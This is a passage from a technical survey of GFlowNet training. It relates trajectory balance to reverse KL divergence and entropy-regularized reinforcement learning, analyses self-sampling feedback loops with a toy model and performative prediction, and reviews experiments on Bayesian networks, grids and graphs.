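The identity holds only if the optimizer treats the drawn trajectories as fixed. The parameters also affect the average loss by changing which trajectories the sampler draws. If we also differentiated through this effect, the gradient in the example would be −1.06 with an estimate of 8 and −1.28 with an estimate of 10, so the constant would no longer drop out. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita, 2024) extends the identity to continuous spaces under the same condition.

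On-policy training therefore does not minimize a network's average loss on its own samples, even though the training curve plots that loss. The average loss was 1.93 for network A and 1.28 for network B, while their reverse KL divergences were 0.38 and 0.31.

This gradient is easy to get wrong in code. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, describe a mistake that was common in open-source software for training language models. The programs held the samples constant and differentiated the log-ratio, which gives a gradient that averages exactly zero. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio instead gives the correct gradient.

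Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, had already found a related loss for variational inference. Their log-variance loss is half the variance of the log-ratio between sampler and target, under any reference distribution $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{r}\!\left(\log\frac{P_F}{P_R}\right).$$

Adding a constant to a quantity leaves its variance unchanged, so this loss needs no estimate of the partition function. In practice, one subtracts the batch's average log-ratio from each sample's log-ratio. If one holds $r$ fixed while differentiating and then sets it to the sampler's own distribution, the gradient again equals that of the reverse KL divergence. Whitammer and colleagues point out that on-policy trajectory balance has the same expected gradient for the forward policy if it uses the best $Z_\theta$ for each batch.

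*Improved sampling via learned diffusions* (2023) applies this loss to samplers that turn random noise into a sample in many small steps. At the exact solution, the gradient of the loss has no noise because every sample has the same log-ratio. A capacity-limited sampler cannot reach that solution, so its updates generally stay noisy even at its best parameters.

### The same update as reinforcement learning

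REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning, draws a trajectory, compares its total reward (the return) with a baseline, and makes the trajectory more likely if the return was higher. On-policy trajectory balance does the same thing, with $\log Z_\theta$ as the baseline and $\log R(x)+\log P_B(\tau\mid x)-\log P_F(\tau)$ as the return. The return minus the baseline is $-h(\tau)$.

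Whitammer and colleagues show that, at a suitable learning rate, updating $\log Z_\theta$ is the same as keeping a running average of the returns. If the policy doesn't change, the estimate converges to $\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(P_F\|P_R)$. An imperfect sampler trained on its own samples therefore tends to underestimate the partition function.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, derive the corresponding statement about the whole objective:

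$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\big[\log R(x)+\log P_B(\tau\mid x)-\log P_F(\tau)\big]=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(P_F\|P_R).$$

The average of $-\log P_F$ is the entropy of the sampler's trajectories, a measure of how varied they are. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes the return plus an entropy bonus, which is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence. When several paths lead to one object, the divergence between trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between object distributions, so a low trajectory divergence also guarantees that the distribution of sampled objects is close to the target.

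In the wet-grass case, only one path leads to each explanation, so the log of $P_B$ is zero. A perfect sampler has an average log reward of 1.02 and an entropy of 1.28, which add up to $\ln 10\approx2.30$. A sampler that always answers "rain only", the explanation with the largest weight, has a higher average log reward, 1.39, but its entropy is zero, so its total is only 1.39.

The entropy bonus must have a weight of exactly one. With half that weight, the best sampler would draw each explanation in proportion to the square of its weight, and rain would come up 67% of the time instead of 60%. As the bonus's weight approaches zero, the probability that the best sampler draws "rain only" approaches one.

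The term $\log P_B$ corrects for the number of paths. Suppose the network builds an explanation by adding causes one at a time, in either order. Two paths then lead to "rain and sprinkler" and one to each of the others. Without the correction, entropy-regularized reinforcement learning would count "rain and sprinkler" twice and draw it 33% of the time instead of 20%. Because of this bias, earlier researchers concluded that the equivalence holds only when every object has a single path. Tiapkin and colleagues show that it holds in general if the reward for each step includes the logarithm of its backward probability. They note that earlier reinforcement learning experiments left out these rewards and weighted entropy differently, which explains the biased results.

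Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, extend the correction to problems where rewards also arrive at intermediate steps. They also prove a stronger equivalence between trajectory balance with a fixed backward policy and path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning method published in 2017. The two losses are the same up to a constant factor. This holds for each trajectory, and therefore under any sampling distribution, on-policy or off-policy. The logarithm of the flow through a state corresponds to the state's value, which is the expected return from that state onward, including the entropy bonus.

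Language model fine-tuning often has this form too. As Fawkes and Hartford explain, developers commonly maximize a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. This is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution, the reference model's distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one.

### Two readings of one update

One can find the identity reassuring. The weights 2, 4, 3 and 1 stay the same whatever the sampler does. A high reward alone doesn't favor an outcome, since a sufficiently flexible sampler that draws "rain only" more than 40% of the time will learn to draw it less often. On this reading, the objective is only to get the probabilities right, and it resembles reinforcement learning only in notation.

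A system that tries out answers, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely is doing reinforcement learning, even if its loss is called something else. Only the entropy term keeps it from maximizing reward alone, by placing the optimum at the target distribution. A capacity-limited network never reaches that optimum and instead ends up at the best trade-off between log reward and entropy that its parameters allow.

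The mathematics supports both readings, so measuring the average on-policy update could not decide between them. Training off-policy does not make the method purely epistemic either, because path consistency learning is still a reinforcement learning method when trained off-policy. However, *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) stresses that these equivalences concern an entropy-regularized objective, which differs from the standard reinforcement learning objective. An agent with the standard objective would always answer "rain only".

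Consequence-dependent bias depends more on where the reward comes from than on whether the method is called regression or reinforcement learning. If the reward depended on events after the answer's release, the "fixed target" would include those events, and regression would favour answers with well-rewarded effects just as reinforcement learning would. If the reward is fixed in advance, the warning applies instead to content-dependent bias, because the reverse KL divergence penalizes some errors much less than others.

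### What a capacity limit changes

If the network can match the target exactly, forward and reverse KL are both zero at that match. Otherwise, minimizing each one leaves different errors. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's draws and forward KL over the target's, so each mostly weights errors on outcomes that are common under the distribution it averages over.

An outcome that should appear once in a thousand draws but makes up 10% of the samples adds 0.46 to the reverse KL divergence. An outcome that should make up 10% but appears once in a thousand draws contributes −0.005. Undersampling an outcome increases the divergence only because the missing probability has to go to other outcomes. A sampler that leaves out outcomes with a total probability of $m$, and keeps the rest in the correct ratio, has a reverse KL divergence of $-\ln(1-m)$, or about 0.11 if $m$ is 10%, and an infinite forward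 KL divergence.

Sampling impossible outcomes has the opposite effect. If 10% of the samples are outcomes that the target rules out and the rest are in the correct ratio, the forward KL is 0.11 and the reverse KL is infinite.

Reverse KL is therefore mode-seeking. A network too simple to fit two separate modes (regions of high probability) may achieve a lower reverse KL by fitting one well and ignoring the other. Forward KL is mass-covering, which means it makes the network spread its probability over both modes, even if this also puts some on the improbable outcomes between them. Richter and colleagues remark that variational approximations typically underestimate the spread of the posterior, as one would expect from minimizing reverse KL.

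This asymmetry comes from the choice of samples, since the squared log-ratio is symmetric. When the sampler rarely draws an outcome, its error on that outcome rarely enters the average.

In the small wet-grass network, which is a mild case, the reverse KL divergence has a single minimum, at a probability of 0.62 for rain and 0.50 for the sprinkler. The divergence there is 0.09, well below that of networks A and B, and on-policy training moves both networks towards it.

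| Explanation | Correct probability | Best by reverse KL | Best by forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Rain only | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A user who asked only about rain would get 62% from the first sampler and exactly 60% from the second. In this family of networks, minimizing forward KL always gives the correct separate probabilities of rain and sprinkler. Both samplers still give a badly wrong probability for the two occurring together.

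### Where the identity stops

The derivation assumed a fixed backward policy. Many GFlowNets learn this policy as well, because doing so can speed up training. The forward policy's update at each step still follows the reverse KL gradient for the current backward policy, but the backward policy follows a different rule. Writing $\phi$ for its parameters, Whitammer and colleagues show that its average on-policy gradient is the gradient of a surrogate loss:

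$$\nabla_\phi\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_F}\!\left(\log\frac{P_R(\tau)}{P_F(\tau)}\right)^{\!2}+2\log\frac{Z_\theta}{Z}\;\mathrm{KL}(P_F\|P_R)\right].$$

The first term resembles a divergence, but its function, $(\log u)^2$, stops being convex once the target probability of a trajectory exceeds about 2.7 times the sampler's. The second term can fall as the KL divergence grows, because its coefficient is negative whenever $Z_\theta$ is too low. Once $Z_\theta$ has settled at its on-policy value, the two terms together have the same gradient as the variance of the log-ratio. Training the backward policy then evens out the errors across trajectories rather than minimizing the KL divergence.

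Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem also assumes a fixed backward policy. They suggest treating the training of both policies as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other looks for the best policy. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients*, recover a KL divergence for the backward policy by changing the samples. They start from finished objects and use the backward policy itself to sample the paths that led to them. They also include the partition function estimate in the identity, which adds a penalty for the squared error in the estimate's logarithm.

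With a fixed backward policy, on-policy trajectory balance and direct minimization of reverse KL can differ only in the noise of their updates. Whitammer and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict this identity: on a grid with several modes, on-policy trajectory balance found a better compromise than either direction of KL. However, they trained the backward policy too. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that noisy or biased gradient estimates made direct KL minimization look worse than it is.

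The identity also fails for off-policy samples, because the score function no longer averages to zero over them. Suppose the wet-grass network, with both probabilities at 1/2, trains on a stored collection in which 40% of the samples are "rain only" and each other explanation makes up 20%. The trajectory balance gradient for rain is −1.34 if the network's estimate of the partition function is 8, and −1.16 if it is 10. With on-policy samples, the gradient was −0.98 for both estimates.

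Importance weights like Shimodaira's would restore the reverse KL gradient on average, but they add a lot of noise when the stored samples differ greatly from the sampler's own draws. Trajectory balance doesn't use them, so a capacity-limited network is back in the situation of the two skies. If training mixes the current policy with some random steps, the network's compromise doesn't exactly follow either a fixed weighting or reverse KL.

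### Choosing the divergence

If squaring the log-ratio leads to reverse KL, other functions of the log-ratio might lead to other divergences. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Squared Error*, proved that different regression losses for GFlowNets do correspond to different divergences. Fawkes and Hartford give a recipe for going from the divergence to the loss. It covers all $f$-divergences, which have the form $\mathbb{E}_{P_R}[f(P_F/P_R)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. For an imbalance $h$, the loss is

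$$\mathcal{L}_f(h)=\int_0^{h}\big(f'(e^t)-f'(1)\big)\,dt .$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $h$ is $f'(e^h)-f'(1)$, the factor that multiplies the score function in the gradient of the divergence. With a correctly normalized target, the average on-policy gradient of the loss therefore equals the gradient of the chosen divergence. The function $f(u)=u\log u$ gives $h^2/2$, half the trajectory balance loss. Conversely, any smooth, strictly convex loss with its minimum at $h=0$ corresponds to some $f$-divergence.

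The table compares the losses for four divergences when the sampler draws an outcome ten times too rarely or ten times too often.

| Divergence | Loss | Ten times too rarely | Ten times too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $e^{-h}+h-1$ | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| Hellinger | $4e^{-h/2}+2h-4$ | 4.04 | 1.87 |
| Reverse KL | $h^2/2$ | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $e^{h}-h-1$ | 1.40 | 6.70 |

The forward KL loss rises steeply for outcomes the sampler draws too rarely, to compensate for how seldom they appear. If the sampler draws an outcome ten times too rarely, each appearance must count ten times as much. Training then depends on a few rare samples with very large gradients, and it still can't correct for an outcome that never appears. For molecules, Fawkes and Hartford had to stay close to the reverse KL loss to keep training stable.

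When the partition function is unknown, the constant is chosen to minimize the loss over each batch, which generalizes the log-variance method. With off-policy samples, these losses still have the same guarantee as trajectory balance for sufficiently flexible networks, but their gradients no longer match those of the chosen divergence.

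## Theory: feedback between errors and visits

When a capacity-limited sampler trains on its own output, it creates a feedback loop in which its parameters determine which states it visits, the visits determine how much each state counts in the average loss, and minimizing that loss gives new parameters. If fitting a region better also makes the sampler visit it more often, an early imbalance in visits can reinforce itself. We can derive the direction of the average on-policy update from reverse KL, but not how many stable solutions the loop has or which one a given run will reach.

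### Stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied loops of this kind in ordinary prediction. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the bank's model changes the data on which the bank will later retrain it. Write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss. The parameters $\theta_S$ are a stable point if

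$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In words, the model is the best fit to the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data changes nothing.

A stable model need not have the lowest loss, because another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance of heads 75%. A forecast of 83% has a lower expected squared error, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because the coin is more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

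Self-sampled training is a special case of performative prediction in which only the inputs shift. The network's parameters affect how often a state appears but not the target for that state, whereas the bank's predictions change the outcomes themselves. A network that matches every target is therefore a stable point whatever states it visits. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits a sampler because two networks with the same output probabilities visit the same states.

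Retraining converges to a single stable point if the data depend weakly enough on the model. Perdomo and colleagues' condition is $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ how sharply curved the loss is, and $\beta$ how quickly its gradient can change. Each round of retraining then brings any two starting points closer together. The condition on $\rho$ that Hu and colleagues give for GFlowNets has a similar role. When Perdomo and colleagues' condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, every outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. There may also be several stable points, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the later literature, notes that the starting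 point can determine which one retraining reaches.

### A sampler with one adjustable number

The following toy model is only an illustration, but it can be solved completely with simple algebra. A sampler takes two steps, each to the left or right. In the target distribution, the first step is equally likely to go either way, and the second almost always goes the same way as the first. The correct probability of stepping right is 50% at the start, 99.75% after a step right and 0.25% after a step left, or 0, +6 and −6 as logits.

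The network has a single logit $t$ for all three decisions, so it always steps right with probability $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. With three separate logits it could match the target exactly. The loss is the squared error in the logit, added up over the two steps. If a share $w$ of the training trajectories begins with a step to the right, the average loss is

$$t^2+w\,(t-6)^2+(1-w)\,(t+6)^2 ,$$

which has its minimum at $t=3(2w-1)$. If the visits are fixed and even, $w$ is 1/2 and the best logit is 0.

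When the sampler generates its own trajectories, $w$ equals $s(t)$. Since $2s(t)-1=\tanh(t/2)$, the stable points are the solutions of

$$t=3\tanh(t/2).$$

Retraining leaves the logit $t$ unchanged at three values: 0, about 2.58 and about −2.58. The value 0 is unstable, because each round multiplies a small logit by about 1.5, so even the slightest disturbance grows. Suppose the sampler starts by going right 52.5% of the time. It goes right 54% of the time after one round of retraining, 68% after five rounds and 92% after ten, and it settles at 93%. A sampler that starts at 47.5% settles at 7%. Small gradient steps on fresh samples end up at the same values, because each step moves $t$ towards the value that full retraining would choose.

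So the sampler takes one side 93% of the time, although the target for that step is fixed at 50%. The model treats left and right symmetrically, which matters for the safety case.

As $t$ goes from 0 to 2.58, the loss measured on the sampler's own visits falls from 36 to about 22.7, while the same network's loss under even visits rises from 36 to about 49.3. The training curve does not show this rise because it tracks only the loss on the sampler's own visits. At the stable point, the squared error is 11.7 after a step to the right and 73.5 after a step to the left, but only 7% of the training trajectories go left.

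The model does not meet Perdomo and colleagues' condition that $\varepsilon$ be less than $\gamma/\beta$. Raising $t$ by 1 can move up to a quarter of the visits from one state to another whose target logit differs by 12, so $\varepsilon$ is $12/4 = 3$, while $\gamma/\beta$ is 1.

### The divergences in the toy model

The toy model has only four possible trajectories, so we can also compute its KL divergences exactly. The table gives them in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For each logit in the table, the logit with the opposite sign has the same values.

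| Logit $t$ | First step right | Loss on own visits | Loss on even visits | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36.0 | 36.0 | 2.31 | 0.68 |
| 2.58 | 93% | 22.7 | 49.3 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| 3.44 | 97% | 21.0 | 59.6 | 0.78 | 2.79 |
| 5.97 | 99.7% | 36.0 | 107.3 | 0.69 | 5.26 |

Forward KL is lowest at $t=0$, where the network has the correct overall share of steps to the right. Reverse KL is lowest at $t=5.97$, near total collapse to one side. The loss on the sampler's own visits is lowest at $t=3.44$, which Perdomo and colleagues would call the performative optimum. A sampler that could choose its visits to minimize this loss would go further to one side than retraining takes it.

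Retraining stops at 2.58 and reverse KL at 5.97 because they treat the first step differently. The derivative of the reverse KL divergence is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dt}=2\,s'(t)\,\big[\,t-3\tanh(t/2)-3\tanh(t/2)\,\big].$$

The first two terms in the brackets describe how well the logit fits the states the sampler currently visits. Alone, they would give the stable points of retraining. The last term comes from the change in visits. Once the network fits the right side better, a first step to the right leads to a smaller error at the second step, so going right more often reduces the divergence further. On-policy trajectory balance follows the whole derivative on average, as Whitammer and colleagues showed, so it would carry this sampler all the way to 5.97 or −5.97.

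### How strong the feedback has to be

If the second step's target logits are $+a$ and $-a$ instead of +6 and −6, the stable points satisfy $t=\tfrac a2\tanh(t/2)$. The lopsided solutions exist only if $a$ is greater than 4, which means the second step must repeat the first more than 98.2% of the time. With a weaker link between the steps, retraining always returns $t$ to 0. For reverse KL, the lopsided solutions appear once $a$ exceeds 2, which corresponds to a repeat rate of 88%.

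When $a$ is between 2 and 4, retraining therefore converges to the even-handed answer, $t=0$, while on-policy trajectory balance moves away from it. In this range, $t=0$ is also a local maximum of the loss on the sampler's own visits. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a performative prediction example with the same combination, in which methods for finding stable points converge to a maximizer of the loss they were meant to reduce. That convergence is a failure in performative prediction, but here the point with the higher loss is the even-handed answer.

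Early visits can even make the sampler favor the direction that the target makes less likely. Suppose $a$ is again 6, but the correct probability of a first step to the right is 69% instead of 50%. A sampler that starts by going right half the time settles at going right 96% of the time. But if it starts by going right less than about 25% of the time, it settles at 18%. Further training on its own samples will move it from one solution to the other only if chance fluctuations are large enough.

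The loop can also correct itself. Suppose the second step should nearly always reverse the first. A sampler that goes right too often then gets most of its training in a state where it should step left, which lowers the shared logit and reduces the imbalance. The logit's only stable point is 0. Full retraining overshoots 0 and ends up alternating between 2.58 and −2.58, while small gradient steps settle there. Self-chosen samples cause a lasting bias only if the states that share parameters push them in the right combination of directions, which can't be determined from the network's size alone.

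### Multiple fixed points in reinforcement learning

Researchers in approximate dynamic programming found this kind of loop long before GFlowNets existed. Their algorithms estimate each state's value, the total reward expected from there on, with a function too simple to store every value separately. The policy then chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest estimate. De Farias and Van Roy (2000), in *Approximate value iteration with randomized policies*, showed that one standard algorithm of this type may have no fixed point, the counterpart of a stable point. At least one fixed point always exists for a class of policies that choose actions partly at random.

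There can be more than one. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example with a single choice between two paths. The left path goes through states B and D, with true values of 0 and −1, and the right path goes through C and E, with values of 2 and −1. Going right is better because C is worth more than B. But the estimator stores one shared number for B and E and another for C and D.

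A policy that goes left learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. Since C shares its number with D, the policy also values C at −1, so it keeps going left. A policy that goes right learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth −1. It therefore values B at −1 and keeps going right. The algorithm ends up going left if the initial policy goes right at most a quarter of the time, and going right otherwise.

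Both policies perfectly estimate the values of the states they visit, so each has zero loss on its own visits. The toy sampler, by contrast, has a positive loss at all of its stable points, which shows that something is wrong but not where.

In a variant where E is worth 3 instead of −1, the better policy is not a fixed point. A policy that goes right assigns B a value of 3, because B shares its number with E, so it switches to going left. There it learns that B is worth 0 but assigns C a value of −1, so it never switches back.

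Young and Sutton also tested small neural networks, with 30 runs each. With four hidden units, the networks reached good performance in every example, though very slowly in the variant just described. Networks with two hidden units were too small to represent all the values. In the example with two fixed points, many of these smaller networks first approached the worse one, but all 30 eventually reached the better one. In the variant, most ended up with the worse policy, while seven kept switching between the two policies. Networks can therefore sometimes move away from a fixed point that is bad in theory, at least when they take some random actions and replay old experience, as these did.

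How much of this carries over to samplers depends on the update rule. The algorithms in these examples alternate between estimating values and choosing actions, and the two steps together don't minimize any single objective. Young and Sutton point out that REINFORCE avoids cycles, given suitable step sizes, and that the best policy the network can represent is always one of its fixed points. REINFORCE has these properties because it follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a single objective. The same reasoning applies to on-policy trajectory balance with a fixed backward policy, whose objective is the reverse KL divergence. That objective can still have several local minima, as in the toy model, where the two best solutions by reverse KL are also the two most lopsided.

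### Bias from self-chosen questions

In active learning, labels are expensive, so a model repeatedly picks an example that looks informative from an unlabelled pool, and a person or an experiment supplies the label. Like a sampler's pointwise targets, the labels are correct whichever examples the model picks. But the labelled examples don't represent the pool, so their average loss is a biased estimate of the pool's average loss.

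Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that remove this bias. If the pool has $N$ examples and the model will choose $M$ of them, the $m$-th choice gets the weight

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the model picked that example. Picking at random gives every example a weight of 1. Suppose the model picks 10 examples from a pool of 100. If its first pick had a probability of 5%, five times the random rate, the weight is 0.27. If the probability was only 0.2%, the weight is 4.6. Every example in the pool must have some chance of selection, since no weight can make up for an example that the model never picks.

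Whether the correction helps depends on the model's capacity. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to nonlinear data. The weights brought the line close to the one that the whole pool would have given, whereas the unweighted line followed the unusual points that active learning had picked too often. When they trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to classify small images, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss, but the networks performed about as well as without the weights or slightly worse.

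Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes the training loss too low. Active learning selects difficult examples, which makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so removing only one can do harm. A straight line barely overfits, so selection bias is the larger problem for that model.

Active learning and self-sampling distort the loss in opposite directions. An active learner keeps choosing examples it expects to get wrong, so its training loss overstates its errors. The toy sampler mostly visits the side it fits well, so its loss understates its errors. Reweighting would help here too. Weighting each visit to the left side by about 7 and each visit to the right side by about 0.5 would make the two sides count equally, and the best logit would again be 0.

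### Why train on one's own visits

The usual argument for training a sampler on its own visits is that accuracy matters most in the states it will actually reach. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, make this argument for programs that learn to copy an expert, such as one that steers a car in a racing game. If the program trains only on the expert's driving, its first mistake may take it to a part of the road that the expert never visited, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

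If the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, it may make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. If $\epsilon$ is instead its error rate in the states that it visits itself, the expected number of mistakes is $T\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the program may make up to 10 mistakes in the first case, and the expected number in the second is 0.1.

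DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, lets the program drive, asks the expert what to do in each state the program reached, adds the answers to a dataset, and retrains the program on the whole dataset. They note that the loss on self-chosen states can have several minima even if the loss at each state is convex. This happens in the toy model, whose loss is a parabola for any fixed set of visits but has two minima when the model's own behavior determines the visits.

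Keeping all the old data, as DAgger does, would slow the toy sampler's drift. A small imbalance would grow only as the square root of the number of rounds. The drift would still end at 2.58 or −2.58, because the average of all past visits eventually matches the current policy.

Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* gives a second argument, which applies to value estimates that treat groups of states as one. The smallest error that any such estimate can achieve limits how much worse than optimal the resulting policy can be. If future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the standard bound on the normalized loss in performance is 396 times this error, and the loss can come arbitrarily close to that bound when the fit weights all states equally. If the weights match how often the final policy visits each state, the bound is about twice the error. Van Roy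 calls this definition circular because the weights depend on the policy, which depends on the weights. Weights that satisfy it may not exist unless the policy explores a little.

Training on its own visits also helps the toy sampler produce fewer mismatched trajectories, in which the two steps point in different directions. These make up only 0.25% of the target distribution. With even visits, the best network produces them half the time, compared with 13% at the stable point of retraining and 0.5% at the minimum of reverse KL. The lopsided samplers are therefore much better for someone who needs a single plausible trajectory.

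The argument fails when a user asks about the region that the sampler rarely visits. "Left, then left" should make up almost half of all trajectories, but at a logit of 2.58 it makes up 0.5%. The sampler's probability of going left on the first step is 7% instead of 50%, and its probability of going right after a step to the left is 93% instead of 0.25%. Ross and colleagues' guarantee covers only mistakes in the states that the program reaches when it runs. That is enough for a program that only has to drive well, but people use a posterior sampler to find out how probable various explanations are, including the ones it rarely draws.

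Random exploration can break the loop, but only if there is a lot of it. If a tenth of the first steps in training are random, the toy sampler still settles at 89% instead of 93%. The lopsided solutions disappear only when more than a third of the first steps are random. The sampler then returns to $t=0$, and half of its trajectories are mismatched again.

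## Experiments on discrete objects with a known target

When a problem is small enough for a computer to list every object, researchers can add up all the rewards to get the exact target distribution. They can also compute the exact probability that a trained sampler produces each object. To do this, they start with a probability of 1 at the empty initial state and pass it on, step by step, to the states that can follow.

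Most studies summarize the comparison with one number, often the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages the KL divergences from the sampler and from the target to an even mixture of the two. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they don't overlap at all.

### The same network with different samples

Whitammer and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy training on Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. A set of 100 observations usually fits many diagrams, and the task is to sample from the posterior over them. The sampler starts with no arrows and adds one at a time. Five variables allow about 29,000 diagrams, few enough to compute the posterior exactly.

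All the samplers used the same fixed backward policy and the same type of graph neural network, which represents each node by combining information from its neighbours. The off-policy runs used a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over 20 random seeds.

| Training | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy trajectory balance | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
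| On-policy reverse KL | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Off-policy trajectory balance | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.000544 |
| Off-policy reverse KL | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods are about equally accurate, as expected, since they have the same average gradient. With five variables, a divergence of 0.277 is very large. A sampler would score about that if it left out diagrams with 60% of the posterior probability and drew the others in the correct proportions. A score of 0.000544 would correspond to leaving out less than 0.2%.

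The off-policy result shows that this type of network can represent the posterior almost perfectly. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain the large on-policy error, which arose when the network was trained on its own samples.

The replay buffer may have helped by bringing back diagrams that the sampler had stopped drawing. But stored samples alone were not enough, because off-policy reverse KL also used them and had the worst result with four and five variables. Whitammer and colleagues attribute this to noise from its importance weights.

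The methods were also tested on a 128 by 128 grid, this time with a learned backward policy. The sampler starts in one corner and increases one coordinate at a time until it stops. The target has four equally rewarded regions, one near each corner, with rewards of up to 2.501 per cell. The three quarters of the grid between them have a reward of only 0.001 per cell. Off-policy samplers were less likely to stop early, which greatly sped up trajectory balance. On-policy reverse KL struggled on this grid, but it did as well as on-policy trajectory balance on a 64 by 64 grid with a background reward of 0.1. The hidden layers were the same size on both grids, so the distance between the regions and the low rewards along the way are more likely than capacity to explain why reverse KL struggled on the larger one.

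A third experiment, on molecules, covered 64 combinations of algorithm, learning rate and reward sharpness. Off-policy trajectory balance again performed best. There were too many molecules to compute the target, so the measure was the correlation between a molecule's log-reward and its log-probability of being sampled. A perfect sampler has a correlation of 1, but so does one whose log-probability rises by only 0.58 for each unit of log-reward, and that sampler would draw high-reward molecules far too rarely. A high correlation is therefore only weak evidence that a sampler is unbiased.

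### Outcomes that are hard to reach

Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, give an example without any capacity limit. A sampler moves along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. The reward is 101 for stopping at the first or last state and 1 for stopping anywhere else. The correct sampler stops at each end about 34% of the time (101/300). The model is tabular, so it can represent this distribution exactly.

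If the sampler initially moves on with probability 0.5 at every state, it reaches the end of a chain of $N+1$ states with probability $0.5^N$, or about $10^{-30}$ for 100 states. Training raises the chance of moving on through the low-reward states, but on-policy training still took about 190,000 trajectories to find the last state. Until then, a sampler that fits everything it has visited stops at the first state 101/199 of the time, or 51%.

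This is purely an exploration failure. Both ends have the same reward, but the sampler more often produces the one that takes fewer steps to reach. The order in which a sampler builds its objects can therefore bias it towards some of them, even if they have equal probability under the target.

Malek and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks on grids that had a background reward of only 0.0001. Multiplying their error per cell by the number of cells gives a total absolute error of 1.50 for on-policy training on grids with sides of 32, 64 and 128. A sampler that puts all its probability on one of the four regions would have exactly this error, because it gives that region 0.75 too much and the other three 0.25 too little each. On a four-dimensional grid with sides of 16 and sixteen regions, the total is 1.87, which again matches a sampler that draws from a single region.

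The on-policy results hardly varied between runs. Malek and colleagues attribute them to the sampler getting stuck in the first region it finds, which is presumably where it starts.

### Altering the training distribution

*Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio, 2024) varied the training samples more systematically. Its objects are all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours. The easiest of its three reward functions counts the nodes of each colour. A harder one, "neighbors", checks whether each node has an even number of neighbours of the other colour. The hardest, "cliques", checks for groups of four nodes that are all connected to each other.

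Atanackovic and Bengio first measured how well a network could learn the correct step probabilities without any self-sampling. They computed the exact flow through every state by working backward from the finished graphs, then trained networks to reproduce it, a procedure called distillation. These networks trained on 90% of the graphs but usually matched the target better than GFlowNets that could visit all of them. The exception was the cliques task, where the GFlowNet had a slightly lower Jensen-Shannon divergence. They acknowledge that some information about the held-out graphs leaked into the exact flows. Even so, ordinary GFlowNet training evidently leaves some error that the network could have avoided.

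In the next experiment, the training samples came from a mixture of the current policy and a uniform policy, which reaches all finished graphs about equally often. On the two harder tasks, even a small share of the uniform policy could make the sampling probabilities less accurate. But the network's estimates of the rewards improved, and were best when all the samples came from the uniform policy.

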